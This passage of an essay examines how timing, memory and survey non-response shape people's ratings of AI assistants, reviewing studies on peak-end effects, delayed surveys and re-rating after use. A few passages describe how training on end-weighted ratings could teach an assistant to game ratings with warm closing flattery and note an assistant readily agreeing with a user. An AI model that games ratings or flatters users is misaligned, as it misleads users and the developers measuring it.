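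*Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2022) reports a similar result for systems that help people complete a task. People's overall impression depended more on whether the system made a successful suggestion in the final turn than on what happened earlier. Relevance mattered throughout, with 96% of relevant turns belonging to dialogues that ended up satisfactory, compared with 43% of irrelevant turns. In a laboratory study of complex web searches, satisfaction with a whole session was most closely related to satisfaction with the last query.

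None of this proves that memory gives too much weight to endings. In a task-oriented dialogue, the last turn often contains what the user came for. If the final reply finds her a hotel with a free room, she has good reason to care about it more than the questions before it. In the chatbot study, a worker has also seen nine other turns by the time she rates the tenth, and her opinion of the conversation so far may affect that rating. Late ratings could then match the final score more closely than early ones even if she remembered every turn perfectly.

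Other evidence points in the opposite direction. *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2022) describes a model that predicts satisfaction with a session as a weighted sum of satisfaction with each turn. The model predicted better when the early turns had more weight. Perhaps people judge a conversational search system by whether it understood their question at the start and treat later turns as follow-up. Kahneman and colleagues suspected in 1993 that opening moments dominate some memories.

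The same search model also worked better when highly rated turns had more weight. The paper suggests this is because outside assessors supplied the turn ratings, and their low ratings seem to have been less trustworthy than their high ones, so the improvement may not be an effect of peaks.

For conversations with current language models, the evidence is thin. In *MemUse* (2026), forty people talked with Luke, an AI diary companion built on GPT-4.1-mini, between November 2025 and February 2026. They held 1,872 sessions with 21,575 turns in total, about eleven or twelve per session, and rated each session from 1 to 7. The memory system varied at random across sessions, changing how much Luke could draw on earlier conversations. The session ratings are useful for comparing those systems, but they can't show which turns produced each rating. Someone might give a 7 because Luke was attentive throughout,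 or because it remembered the name of their sick dog once, near the end.

*Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) presents an automatic evaluator that estimates how a particular user would rate a single reply. It uses a summary of her past ratings and conversations, then adjusts the score to how she uses the scale, since two equally satisfied people may give different ratings. The paper recommends this as a cheap screening step before studies with real users. Even perfect estimates for every turn would not show how she combines her judgments of them into a rating of the whole chat.

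A direct test would change the endings of randomly chosen real conversations and compare the ratings, as Redelmeier and colleagues did with colonoscopies. Until someone publishes one, we can only guess the size of the peak-end effect in AI chats from studies of pain, films and older dialogue systems.

### When training assumes that ratings add up

Reinforcement learning usually aims for the highest total reward over a series of steps. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues applied human comparisons to this kind of problem, in work that much of RLHF grew out of. People watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot or a video game and chose the better one. The reward model scored every step, and the Bradley–Terry formula then compared the two sums:

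P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(sum of rewards in A − sum of rewards in B)

This assumption is probably harmless for clips of a second or two, because a peak or an ending has little time to stand out. Reward models for chat assistants often avoid the sum by giving one score to one finished reply. But the assumption comes back when developers want to know how much each turn contributed to a single rating of a twenty-turn conversation.

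A user who follows the peak-end rule prefers the uneven chat to the steady one, although her turn-by-turn experience adds up to 26 in the uneven chat and 30 in the steady one. A reward model that adds up scores for each turn cannot reproduce her preference if it scores every turn accurately. To fit her preference, the model has to learn to score the third and fifth turns of the uneven chat too high, or the solid replies in the steady chat too low.

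The incentives become clearer if we ask what the assistant gains by improving different parts of the uneven chat.

| Version of the chat | Turn ratings | Total | Peak-end score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3, 3, 9, 3, 8 | 26 | 8.5 |
| Much better fourth turn | 3, 3, 9, 8, 8 | 31 | 8.5 |
| Slightly better last turn | 3, 3, 9, 3, 9 | 27 | 9 |
| Excellent last turn | 3, 3, 9, 3, 10 | 28 | 10 |

Improving the fourth reply from poor to good doesn't change the conversation's rating. Adding one point to the last reply raises the rating by half a point, and adding two raises it by a point and a half, because the last reply then also becomes the peak and counts twice.

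Real raters are less extreme than this. Suppose that a rating is half the plain average and half the peak-end score, in line with the evidence that both matter. The much better fourth turn now raises the rating by 0.5, or 0.1 per point of improvement, while the slightly better last turn raises it by 0.35 for a single point. Each point of improvement in the last turn therefore still raises the rating three and a half times as much, and an assistant trained hard on such ratings would learn to concentrate its effort on the ending.

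It could do so with a warm summary, a compliment on the traveller's taste and a wish for good weather, which would improve the last moments of the chat without correcting the ferry times. Replacing per-turn rewards with the unadjusted rating of the whole conversation would not solve this, because a better ending raises that rating too. Models can readily learn the features of an ending, as Meta's assistant did when it learned to say "bye", although the cause there was when people left heart reactions, not how they remembered the conversation.

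Still, a total is a poor standard for chats, though not for pain. Most people want an assistant to finish the job, and adding up mildly positive turns gives a higher score to one that takes longer. Suppose one assistant gets the ferry timetable right on the second attempt, with turn ratings of 4 and 8, and another needs six attempts, with ratings of 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 and 8. The totals are 12 and 28, so the slower assistant scores higher. The peak-end score is 8 for both. The plain average ranks them correctly, at 6 and 4.7.

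A reward model can learn how much each step counts instead of weighting every step equally. *Preference Transformer* (Kim et al., 2023) did this for simulated control tasks. It scored each step, gave each score a weight that depended on the rest of the sequence, and compared sequences by their weighted sums. Like the model for conversational search, it allowed for people who judge a whole sequence by a few parts of it.

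Learned weights should predict people's choices better, but they do not determine what developers should train for. If the weights reflect only that people remember endings better, developers should remove them and optimise the scores of the individual turns. If they reflect which turns mattered to the user, developers should keep them, because the reply with the final itinerary probably should count for more than the greeting. Both explanations can produce the same ratings, so fitting a model to those ratings cannot show which is right.

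Developers could answer part of this question by adding a friendly closing message with no new information to a random half of an assistant's conversations, then asking for ratings at the end of all of them. If the conversations with the message were rated higher, the difference would show how much an assistant could gain from the ending without helping users plan better trips.

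## What does waiting do to a survey answer?

Waiting can change a survey answer even before the person knows how the AI's advice turned out. Suppose a traveller planned a holiday with an assistant last week and leaves next month. If an emailed survey asks her today to rate the itinerary, she may answer differently than she would have at the end of the chat, because she has forgotten some of the conversation and other things have happened to her since. The average across all travellers can also shift because some people who would have answered last week ignore today's email.

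### How one person's answer drifts

A respondent who waits forgets details first. *Belief and Feeling* (Robinson and Clore, 2002) distinguishes an emotion, which belongs to a particular moment, from beliefs about emotion, which are general knowledge, such as "I enjoy planning trips". According to Robinson and Barrett (2009), these beliefs contribute more to reports of past feelings than to reports of current ones.

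If opinions of an assistant work the same way, a traveller who has forgotten which replies were wrong will fall back on her general opinion of the assistant. Suppose she would give the assistant 4 out of 5 overall, and a week later her rating of a chat is halfway between that 4 and the rating she would have given at the time. A chat she would have rated 5 now gets 4.5, and one she would have rated 2 gets 3. The gap between them has halved, so the late ratings are less useful for finding which chats went wrong.

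The period a question covers also affects the answer. In *The "Memory-Experience Gap" for Affect Does Not Reflect a General Memory Bias*, Anvari, Moeck and colleagues (2024) had 399 people rate their feelings over a week. People rated both good and bad feelings higher for the week as a whole than for its days on average. When they rated each day again from memory at the end of the week, their ratings were lower than the ones they had given during the week, so the gap doesn't seem to come from memory exaggerating feelings, as psychologists had often thought. People can therefore answer "How was the assistant this month?" and "How was this chat?" differently even if they remember everything.

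Bad feelings also tend to fade faster than good ones, which psychologists call the *fading affect bias*. Walker and Skowronski (2009) review the evidence in *The Fading Affect Bias*, including a 1970 study in which 26 people recorded events in a diary and rated how strongly they felt about them. A week later, the feelings about unpleasant events had faded more. Later diary studies found the same after three and a half months, a year and four and a half years, although the one-year study had only six participants and the longest had one. People remembered the good and bad events about equally clearly, so forgetting the bad ones doesn't explain the difference.

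*Marijuana Consumption and Reactivity Are Positively Associated with the Fading Affect Bias* summarises earlier findings that the bias appears within 12 hours, stays constant for three months and then grows. If that applies to AI chats, it would affect a survey the next morning and one a month later about equally.

Hoehne and Zimprich (2025), in *Evidence for a fading affect bias in subjectively assessed affect changes*, collected 12,314 memories from 2,163 adults, all of events more than a year old. The feeling had weakened in 39.7% of the negative memories and 14.8% of the positive ones. Another 10% of the negative memories had become positive overall, while only 2.2% of the positive ones had become negative. One weakness is that participants rated their original and current feelings in the same session. *Overestimating the intensity of negative emotion in autobiographical memory* (2024)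 found that people exaggerate how bad they felt in the past, which could make a feeling seem to have faded when it hadn't. The diary studies avoid this problem because people rated each event when it happened.

Fading raises the average more when more of the experiences were bad, so waiting raises a bad assistant's ratings more than a good one's. Suppose, on a scale from −3 to 3, that a good chat leaves a feeling of 2, which fades to 1.8, and a bad chat leaves a feeling of −2, which fades to −1. If half the chats were good, the average rises from 0 to 0.4 without anyone learning anything new. If 80% were good, it rises only from 1.2 to 1.24, because the small drops from the many good chats almost cancel out the large rises from the few bad ones.

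The effect is probably smaller for chats than in these studies. Hoehne and Zimprich's participants chose events that had moved them strongly, averaging over 6 on a scale from 1 to 7, and few people feel that strongly about a routine chat. Some bad feelings also last. Buzzo, Cardenas Egusquiza and Berntsen (2026), in *Guilt Endures While Anger Fades*, report that people felt worse about wrongs they had done when they recalled them than they had at the time, while their feelings about wrongs done to them faded as usual. Someone who sent her sister a cruel message drafted by an assistant may therefore rate the assistant lower a month later than she would have at the time, even if her sister never replied.

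People also tend to remember good features as belonging to the option they chose and bad features as belonging to the one they rejected, an effect called *choice-supportive bias*. A traveller who chose the assistant's itinerary over a guidebook's may later remember the awkward night bus as part of the guidebook's plan, when it was part of the assistant's. If she had chosen the guidebook's plan, the same bias would make the assistant's seem worse.

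This makes it risky to check old comparisons by asking people about them from memory. Suppose a user sees two itineraries, picks A, and says a week later that A was better. She may only be remembering that she chose A and crediting it with whatever she liked about either plan, so her answer doesn't confirm that she chose well.

Finally, waiting gives unrelated events more time to affect the answer, though they can affect an immediate rating too. By the time the survey arrives, the traveller may have had six more chats with the same assistant, read a news story about the company that makes it, or seen its subscription price go up. The study of exaggerated bad feelings also found that people's current feelings and well-being influenced how they remembered past emotions. In a French survey of hospital outpatients, people who were more satisfied with their lives gave their care higher scores,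 whichever department they had visited.

### Who still answers

A survey average can also change when nobody has changed their mind, because satisfied and dissatisfied people may reply at different rates. This error is called *non-response bias*.

Suppose 1,000 people used an assistant to plan a trip, and half were satisfied. A survey at the end of the chat gets replies from 15% of the satisfied users and 5% of the dissatisfied ones, which is 75 satisfied replies and 25 dissatisfied ones, so the survey shows 75% satisfaction. Now suppose the company waits a week before asking. Satisfied users have lost interest and only 6% of them reply, while 4% of the dissatisfied users do. The survey then gets 30 satisfied replies and 20 dissatisfied ones, so it shows 60% satisfaction.

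| | Satisfied | Dissatisfied | Share satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| Replies at the end of the chat | 75 | 25 | 75% |
| Replies a week later | 30 | 20 | 60% |

Satisfaction seems to have dropped by 15 points in a week, although every user thinks exactly what she thought before. The later survey is also closer to the truth, despite getting half as many replies. In general, if a share p of users is satisfied, and satisfied and dissatisfied users reply at rates a and b,

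share satisfied among replies = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

The error depends on the ratio of a to b, because multiplying both reply rates by the same number doesn't change the result. A survey of a million users with the same reply rates would still show 75%.

The company can't calculate this ratio, because it doesn't know how the silent users feel. After the first survey, it has 75 satisfied replies, 25 dissatisfied ones and 900 users who didn't reply. True satisfaction could be anywhere from 7.5%, if all 900 were dissatisfied, to 97.5%, if all were satisfied.

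Asking the same people twice helps separate changes in the answers from changes in who replies. Suppose 40 users answered both surveys, and the same 24 said they were satisfied each time. Satisfaction among the 40 was 60% both times, so the drop from 75% to 60% came from the people who answered only once. But those 40 may be unusually patient, and they may repeat their first answer to be consistent. The company can check for this repetition by sending only the later survey to some randomly chosen users.

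### Patients asked on site and at home

Hospitals have compared immediate and later surveys for decades. *Construction of a questionnaire measuring outpatients' opinion of quality of hospital consultation* (Gasquet, Villeminot and colleagues, 2004) describes a survey of outpatients in ten departments of three Paris-area hospitals. Researchers randomly assigned patients to fill in a questionnaire straight after seeing the doctor or to receive it at home by post. Those who answered at the hospital gave higher scores on every scale, from making the appointment to the consultation itself.

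At home, 73.7% of patients answered after up to three reminders, compared with 57% at the hospital, where some may have been in a hurry because a relative or taxi was waiting. The patients who answered at home could therefore have differed from those who answered at the hospital, even though the questionnaires were randomly assigned.

This doesn't seem to explain the whole gap. Only 40.2% of the home group answered before any reminder, and those who answered after one gave about the same scores. Willingness to answer therefore seems to have had little to do with satisfaction, although more than a quarter of the home group never replied.

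The same result makes it doubtful that the passage of time lowered the scores. Reminders went out a week apart, so people who needed two or three answered weeks later than the others, yet their scores were no lower. Privacy may have mattered more. Gasquet and colleagues suggest that patients give their real opinion more readily when they have had time to think and are safely back home. The patients may also have learned something in the meantime, for example that a new drug made them feel ill, so the study doesn't separate the effect of delay from the effect of knowing the outcome.

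Other hospital studies show that other differences can easily be mistaken for an effect of time. Willner (2023), in *Real Time Surveys Lead to Better Patient Satisfaction Scores*, compared the answers emergency patients gave medical students in person before discharge with answers to the hospital's mailed survey. Patients scored the hospital 79.2 in person and 75.6 by mail on whether they felt informed about their treatment and diagnosis. But patients were not randomly assigned to the two surveys, and the in-person patients were talking to someone. In *Comparing Inpatient Satisfaction Collected via a Web-Based Questionnaire Self-Completion*, average satisfaction was 72.0 by telephone and 68.9 online, so the way patients are asked may account for a gap nearly as large.

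Ratings of different parts of an experience can also move in opposite directions. *Evaluation of patient satisfaction of an outpatient gastroscopy service* compared interviews on site with later interviews by phone. In the later interviews, patients rated the wait for an appointment better but the staff's manner and explanations worse. Perhaps their annoyance at the wait had faded, and they no longer felt they had to be polite once the staff weren't nearby. A single overall score could have stayed the same despite both changes.

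People have less reason to be polite to a chatbot than to a nurse they may see again, so the gap between hospital and home ratings may be larger than the gap for an AI assistant. Still, a company that replaces a pop-up survey with an emailed one changes the timing, the setting and probably the respondents, and any of these could explain a drop in satisfaction.

### When shops ask for reviews

Jung, Ryu and colleagues (2023), in *Ask for Reviews at the Right Time*, tested timing itself on a much larger scale, in two field experiments with South Korean online shops. The first involved 8,123 customers of a travel marketplace, who could be sent a phone notification 1, 5, 9 or 13 days after their tour or activity, asking for a review. The second involved 291,954 customers of a fashion shop, with delays from 16 hours to 14 days. At each delay, the researchers randomly chose who received a reminder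 and who didn't, so each delay had its own control group.

Early reminders reduced the number of reviews and late ones increased it. *Wait Just a Minute* (2024), the researchers' own summary, gives the share of fashion customers who posted a review:

| Time of the reminder | Without a reminder | With a reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest group | 7.78% | 7.31% |
| Latest group | 1.32% | 2.16% |

Per 1,000 customers, the early reminder reduced the number of reviews by about five and the late one increased it by about eight. Far more people post early, with or without a reminder, so this doesn't mean that companies get more reviews by waiting. The late reminder prompted reviews from a few customers who would not otherwise have posted.

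Jung and colleagues think people resent being told to write a review before they have got round to it, but that a reminder at two weeks helps because they have forgotten by then. The experimental results fit this explanation but aren't direct evidence of resentment. Early reminders did the most harm among young customers and for purchases such as travel, which people have to experience before they can judge.

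The timing of reminders had almost no effect on the reviews' star ratings, positivity or length, though late reminders made the late reviews somewhat more specific. The reminders changed how many people replied without noticeably changing what the average reviewer thought, which is reassuring for anyone worried about who answers. But these customers had already taken the tour or received the clothes, so they were giving hindsight ratings. The experiments can't show how a traveller's opinion of an itinerary changes before she leaves home.

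Companies differ widely in how long they wait to ask for a review. *When to Ask Customers for Feedback* (2023), an article by the same researchers, notes that Tripadvisor, Hotels.com and Booking.com ask immediately after checkout. Reviews.io, which collects reviews for brands, advises online shops to ask 7 to 30 days after they fulfil an order, depending on the industry. Judge.me, a similar service, lets each seller set the number of days.

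An AI company can't simply copy these delays, because a hotel guest knows how her stay went when she checks out, while a traveller who closes a chat has only a plan. Surveying the traveller at that moment is like asking a hotel guest for a review as she books the room.

### Designing a delayed survey

The simplest remedy for forgetting is to show the original output again, as Gebreegziabher and colleagues' browser extension does. By rereading the itinerary, the traveller can see that the night bus was in the assistant's plan, not the guidebook's. But rereading it won't show her how much checking she had to do elsewhere or bring back her irritation at the third wrong ferry time. The cold-water experiments suggest she may also ignore some of what she rereads.

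Specific questions give her less room to fall back on general beliefs. She could answer "How satisfied are you?" with her opinion of the assistant, the company or her week, but "Did you have to correct any dates or prices?" is about this chat. Answers about specific facts can still be unreliable. Gasquet and colleagues had 38 patients fill in the questionnaire twice at home. The patients' overall scores agreed closely, but they often changed their answer about whether the doctor had warned them about side effects. Agreement on that question was 0.17, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Developers should get facts from logs or booking records where they can, and save the survey for what only the user knows.

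It also helps to let an event trigger the survey. A survey sent seven days after every chat reaches one traveller before she has booked anything, another after she has booked the whole trip and a third on her way home from a weekend away, so their ratings are based on different amounts of knowledge. Asking each traveller when she makes her first booking would make the answers easier to compare, because all of them would have started using the plan. People who abandon the plan may never make a booking, so a company could send them a separate survey after a fixed time, asking whether they used the plan and why they stopped.

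Reminders get replies from many of the people who don't answer a survey at first. In *Predictors of patient satisfaction with hospital health care*, a mailed survey, 73.5% of patients eventually took part, but only about half of those answered the first mailing. The people who never answered had stayed in hospital longer on average, and longer stays went with lower satisfaction on some questions. Reminders can therefore greatly raise the reply rate and still miss some of the least satisfied people.

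A more reliable method is to pick a small random sample of the users who didn't answer and try hard to reach all of them. In the earlier example, 900 of 1,000 users didn't answer the survey at the end of the chat, and 425 of those 900 were satisfied. Suppose the company phones 180 of the 900, chosen at random, and all of them answer. On average, 85 will say they were satisfied, which scales up to 425 of the 900. Adding the 75 satisfied users who answered the survey gives 500 out of 1,000, the true figure.

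Some of the 180 won't pick up, and those who do may give kinder answers on the phone than they would online. The company can estimate this difference by also calling a few people who already answered online and comparing their two answers.

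## Do people judge AI outputs differently after using them?

The most direct way to find out is to have people rate an AI output, use it, and then rate it again. Very few studies have done this. Others compare a judgment made at the time with a different measure taken later, such as how people feel after a month, so they only partly show whether using an output changes how people judge it.

### Ratings of the same reply two days apart

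Gebreegziabher and colleagues did have people rate the same replies twice. Eight people, most of them students, used their browser extension, BITE, for two weeks of ordinary conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. When a conversation was about a topic such as travel, shopping or homework, BITE asked for ratings from 1 to 5. It asked again when a related email appeared, 44 hours later on average. Across the 71 conversations with both sets of ratings, the changes were:

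| Quality | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell | Average change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 | .045 |
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 | above .1 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 | above .1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 | .068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 | .083 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if nothing had really changed. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below .05, and only the difference in trust meets that threshold.

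The p-values don't seem to match the counts. If clarity ratings were as likely to rise as to fall, 29 independent changes would all go the same way about once in 270 million studies, so the p-value for clarity should be tiny, but it is .068. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which was used here, gives .068 when there are only four changes, all in the same direction. It gives .083, the value for harmfulness, when there are three equal changes in the same direction. Gebreegziabher and colleagues therefore probably combined each person's ratings before running the test on the eight people, though they don't say so. If so, the clarity result comes from changes in only four people's ratings, and the harmfulness result from changes in three people's.

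Comparing people is the better choice because one person's ratings tend to change together. Someone who becomes suspicious of chatbots in the second week may mark down ten conversations for the same reason. But the trust result then depends on eight people at most. Trust was also one of five qualities tested, and a standard correction for five tests would lower the significance threshold from .05 to .01.

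The scale may explain some of the lopsided counts. If a student started with the most favourable rating, such as 5 for clarity or 1 for harmfulness, any careless change the second time could only make it worse. The wording of the second request may also have encouraged changes, since it asked people whether they would rate the conversation any differently after taking action. To measure these effects, the researchers would have needed a group who rated the replies again after two days without using them.

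It is also unclear how many people had learned an outcome by the second rating. BITE treated an email as related to a chat if both were on the same topic and more than half of the distinct words in the two texts appeared in both. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that such an email doesn't prove the person acted on the reply. Homework accounted for 69% of the conversations BITE captured, and an email about an assignment can easily arrive before the student has a grade. So some of these second ratings were probably delayed ratings without hindsight.

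The interviews give better evidence that outcomes sometimes affected ratings. An estate agent was completely sure of ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy and repeated it to colleagues by email. One of them told her that the policy no longer applied, and she lowered her rating after confirming this. A teaching assistant raised his ratings for relevance and accuracy after reading several papers on the subject.

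Another participant said that repeatedly answering the same survey questions had made her notice how readily the assistant agreed with her. The survey made her more critical even though she had not had a bad outcome. A user who wasn't surveyed might never have noticed this.

### Research ideas before and after someone tries them

A larger study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), compared predictions about AI-written ideas with what happened when researchers tried them. It started from an earlier experiment in which experts scored proposals for research on language models. Some proposals came from human experts and others from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the AI's proposals scored higher.

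Si and colleagues then recruited 43 researchers to carry the ideas out. Each chose preferred topics and received a random idea on one of them, without knowing who or what had written it. They spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. A new group of 58 reviewers scored the papers and the code, also without knowing where the ideas came from.

| Average score (1–10) | Experts' ideas: proposal | Experts' ideas: finished paper | AI's ideas: proposal | AI's ideas: finished paper |
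|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The overall score fell by 1.98 for the AI's ideas and by 0.63 for the experts' ideas. Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the experts' ideas on all four measures.

The experts' ideas also ended up scoring higher than the AI's ideas, but the evidence for this reversal is weaker. The experts' lead in the overall score was significant when Si and colleagues counted each of the 181 reviews separately (p = .01), but not when they averaged the reviews of each idea and compared the 43 averages (p = .175).

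The second test is more convincing. Each paper had four or five reviews, and if an experiment had failed, all its reviewers would have seen the same poor results. Their low scores are mostly evidence about one bad idea, so counting each review separately, as the first test did, overstates the evidence about AI ideas in general. The first test also checked only whether the AI scored lower, which made significance easier to reach.

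The larger drop in scores for AI ideas is statistically significant even with 43 ideas because the analysis compares each idea with its own earlier score. Some ideas are much better than others, which makes it hard to tell whether one group's final scores are higher, but this variation matters less when measuring how much each idea's score changed.

However, the study used different reviewers for the proposals and the finished papers, so it didn't measure whether anyone changed their mind. Papers may also get lower overall scores than proposals because a reader can find faults in the experiments and the writing as well as in the idea. The scores for the experts' ideas help to separate this from the effect of the outcome. They fell by only 0.63 from proposal to paper, so the other 1.35 points of the drop for the AI's ideas must have another cause.

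Disappointing results probably explain part of the drop. The experiments tested effectiveness, and the effectiveness score for AI ideas fell by 1.88. But novelty also fell, by 1.05, and running an experiment can't make an idea less new. Perhaps reviewers noticed similarities to earlier work once they had a full paper to read. Si and colleagues also found that reviewers considered more factors when they judged the executed projects. Some of the drop may therefore come from reviewers having more material to examine, which a developer could provide without waiting for an outcome.

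The ranking of the ideas changed, as well as their average scores. For most measures, an idea's score as a proposal was only weakly related to its score as a paper. Among the AI's ideas, the more exciting proposals even tended to become the less exciting papers. If every AI idea had lost the same number of points, developers could still use the early ratings to choose the best ideas, but the weak relationship makes those ratings unreliable for that purpose.

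Claude 3.5 Sonnet was released in 2024, so ideas from current models may hold up better. But reviewers of proposals would still have to guess whether an experiment will work.

### Following personal advice

Reviewers can't score what happens after people ask an assistant about their health, career or relationships, so the usual substitute is to ask those people later how they feel.

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, followed 2,302 people chosen to represent the UK population. Most spent 20 minutes discussing a personal problem with GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Everyone answered questions about mood and well-being before the chat, right after it and two to three weeks later. About 95% came back for the last set, so non-response bias is a much smaller worry than in most delayed surveys.

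At the follow-up, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. Even among people with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed it.

The two groups gave similar answers when asked whether the advice had made them feel better. Right after the chat, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than people who had discussed a hobby, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up two weeks later. A mood question at the end of the chat would therefore have made personal advice look worse than talking about a hobby. People may rate a conversation about a painful subject too low if asked right after it, because of how they feel at that moment.

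People who said they had followed the advice rated its value about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who hadn't. The difference was the same for advice about hobbies, so it doesn't prove that the advice worked. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who are ready to make changes may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. These people may also say what they think the researchers expect. A company that collected delayed ratings only from people who had followed its assistant's advice could therefore get flattering scores on any subject.

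The immediate ratings predicted behaviour to some extent. People were more likely to report later that they had followed the advice if they had said after the chat that they intended to, or if they had found the advice surprising. How valuable they had thought the advice was made no clear difference once the analysis controlled for intention and surprise.

This trial covers one conversation with a model from 2024, and the researchers' software removed potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them. It also relies on participants' own reports that they followed the advice. Participants never rated the same conversation twice on the same question, so the trial can't show whether individual opinions of the advice rose or fell.

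### A month of daily conversations

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed people for longer. They adjusted the internal activations of Llama-3.1-70B, a freely available model, to make five versions that ranged from cold and formal to very warm. The warmer versions joked, claimed to have feelings and behaved as if they wanted a relationship with the user. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 UK adults one version to talk to briefly every weekday for four weeks.

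After each conversation, people rated the model from 0 to 100. In the first session, they rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session, the difference was 4 points. Ratings fell by 0.17 points per session for the warm versions and rose by 0.19 for the cold ones. These changes were small from one day to the next, but together they reduced the difference by 62%.

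Helpfulness ratings, by contrast, were about the same for the warm and cold versions throughout the month. First impressions were therefore misleading about how engaging people would find a model in the long run, but gave a fair idea of how helpful they would find it. Developers who have to rely on early ratings may do better to ask about helpfulness than about enjoyment.

People who talked to a warm version also felt more positive afterwards than people who had talked to a cold one, by about 2.5 points on a 100-point scale, though this benefit shrank over the month. But Kirk and colleagues measured depression, anxiety, loneliness and social contact before and after the four weeks, and found no discernible difference between the two groups. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, with a margin of error of about a twentieth of a standard deviation in either direction, so even a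 modest benefit is unlikely.

Meanwhile, people grew more attached to the AI. Those with a warm version felt about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and expressed more interest in future AI companionship. Among all participants, 23% became sadder about conversations ending while liking the AI less. These people may keep coming back, which is another reason not to treat return visits as approval.

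Participants in this trial gave every rating immediately after a new conversation and never re-rated an earlier one. The trial therefore shows how ratings change as people get used to a model, not how they change once people learn how its advice turned out. Someone may love a joke, be tired of that kind of joke by the end of the month, and still think the first one was funny.

Familiarity can also raise ratings. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a language model on five consecutive days. Only some of the models could draw on personal information. In all groups, people found the model a little more useful and competent with each session. Here too, each rating was about that day's chat. The researchers asked about regret only at the end, and people with a personalised model regretted their decisions and what they had shared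 no more than the others did. The results exclude the roughly 10% of people who started but didn't complete all five sessions. If those people were less impressed, excluding them would make the model look better than it should, but it can't explain why ratings rose among those who stayed.

In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) also found that people who used an assistant for social and emotional conversations over five weeks came to feel more attached to it and to see it as more empathetic. These were again repeated opinions of the assistant as a whole, which don't show whether its earlier replies had helped.

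### When experience leaves a wrong judgment in place

The estate agent corrected her opinion because a colleague contradicted her. In much ordinary work, people get no such correction, and they can use an AI tool for weeks and still be wrong about what it does for them.

The clearest example comes from programmers. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, recruited 16 developers for *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The developers worked on software projects they had contributed to for five years on average, and brought 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs. For most tasks, the researchers used a simulated coin flip to decide whether AI tools were allowed. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, and the Claude models of early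 2025.

Before they started, the developers predicted that AI would cut their task time by 24%. After finishing the study, they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer with AI.

Their first prediction was off by 43 percentage points, and weeks of experience reduced the error by only 4 points. They were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longer, with correlations of 0.64 and 0.59 between forecast and actual times for tasks with and without AI, but they misjudged how AI changed those times.

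One likely reason is that people don't do the same task both with and without AI. A programmer who fixes a bug in 71 minutes with AI doesn't see that she would have fixed it in 60 alone, so she may not realize that AI slowed her down. The work may also have felt faster than it was. Screen recordings showed that developers using AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. Some said that AI made the work less effortful, and people can easily mistake less effort for less time.

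The developers themselves recorded how long they spent on each task, so they supplied the evidence of the slowdown without noticing it. The researchers could detect it because random assignment let them compare similar tasks done with and without AI. Someone who chooses when to use an assistant can't make this comparison, even with perfect records, because the tasks she gives it may be easier or harder than the ones she does alone.

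The 19% slowdown could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 39%, and it applies to experienced people working on large projects they knew well. Becker and colleagues warn that AI may save a lot of time on small or unfamiliar projects. The figure is also out of date. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated that tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten developers from the original study, and 4% less for 47 new ones. Both estimates are compatible with no effect, since the ranges run from 38% less time to 9% more for the original developers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

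METR considers these estimates very weak evidence and thinks AI probably saves developers more time than they suggest. A growing number of developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. The people and tasks that AI helps most were therefore the most likely to be missing. Non-response bias can similarly remove the most satisfied users from a survey.

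Developers who now say that AI makes them faster may well be right, but their conviction is poor evidence either way, because developers in the 2025 trial were just as convinced when AI was making them slower. METR still uses surveys because they are cheap to run and can address questions that are hard to study otherwise. But in a survey about speed and value around March 2026, METR (2026) cautions that people have difficulty answering complex quantitative questions accurately.

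The same problem affects questions that seem suited to an immediate rating. At the end of a chat, a traveller knows how long she spent planning with the assistant. But if a survey asks how much time it saved her, she has to guess how long planning would have taken without it, and taking the trip won't help her answer. On the trip she will find out whether the ferry runs on Tuesdays, but she may not find out that the assistant left out a better island, and she may give the plan five stars because she loved the one she visited.

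### How far judgments move, and which way

The studies use different scales, but their results can be roughly compared by expressing each change as a percentage of the scale's full length. In BITE, trust fell by about 10% of the scale and clarity by 19%. The overall score of AI research ideas fell by 22%, or by 15% after subtracting the drop for experts' ideas. The warm models' lead in engagingness shrank by 7%. These changes are moderate, and the larger ones come from the studies with the least reliable comparisons. BITE had eight participants and no control group, and the study of research ideas compared ratings from reviewers who read papers with ratings from others who read proposals.

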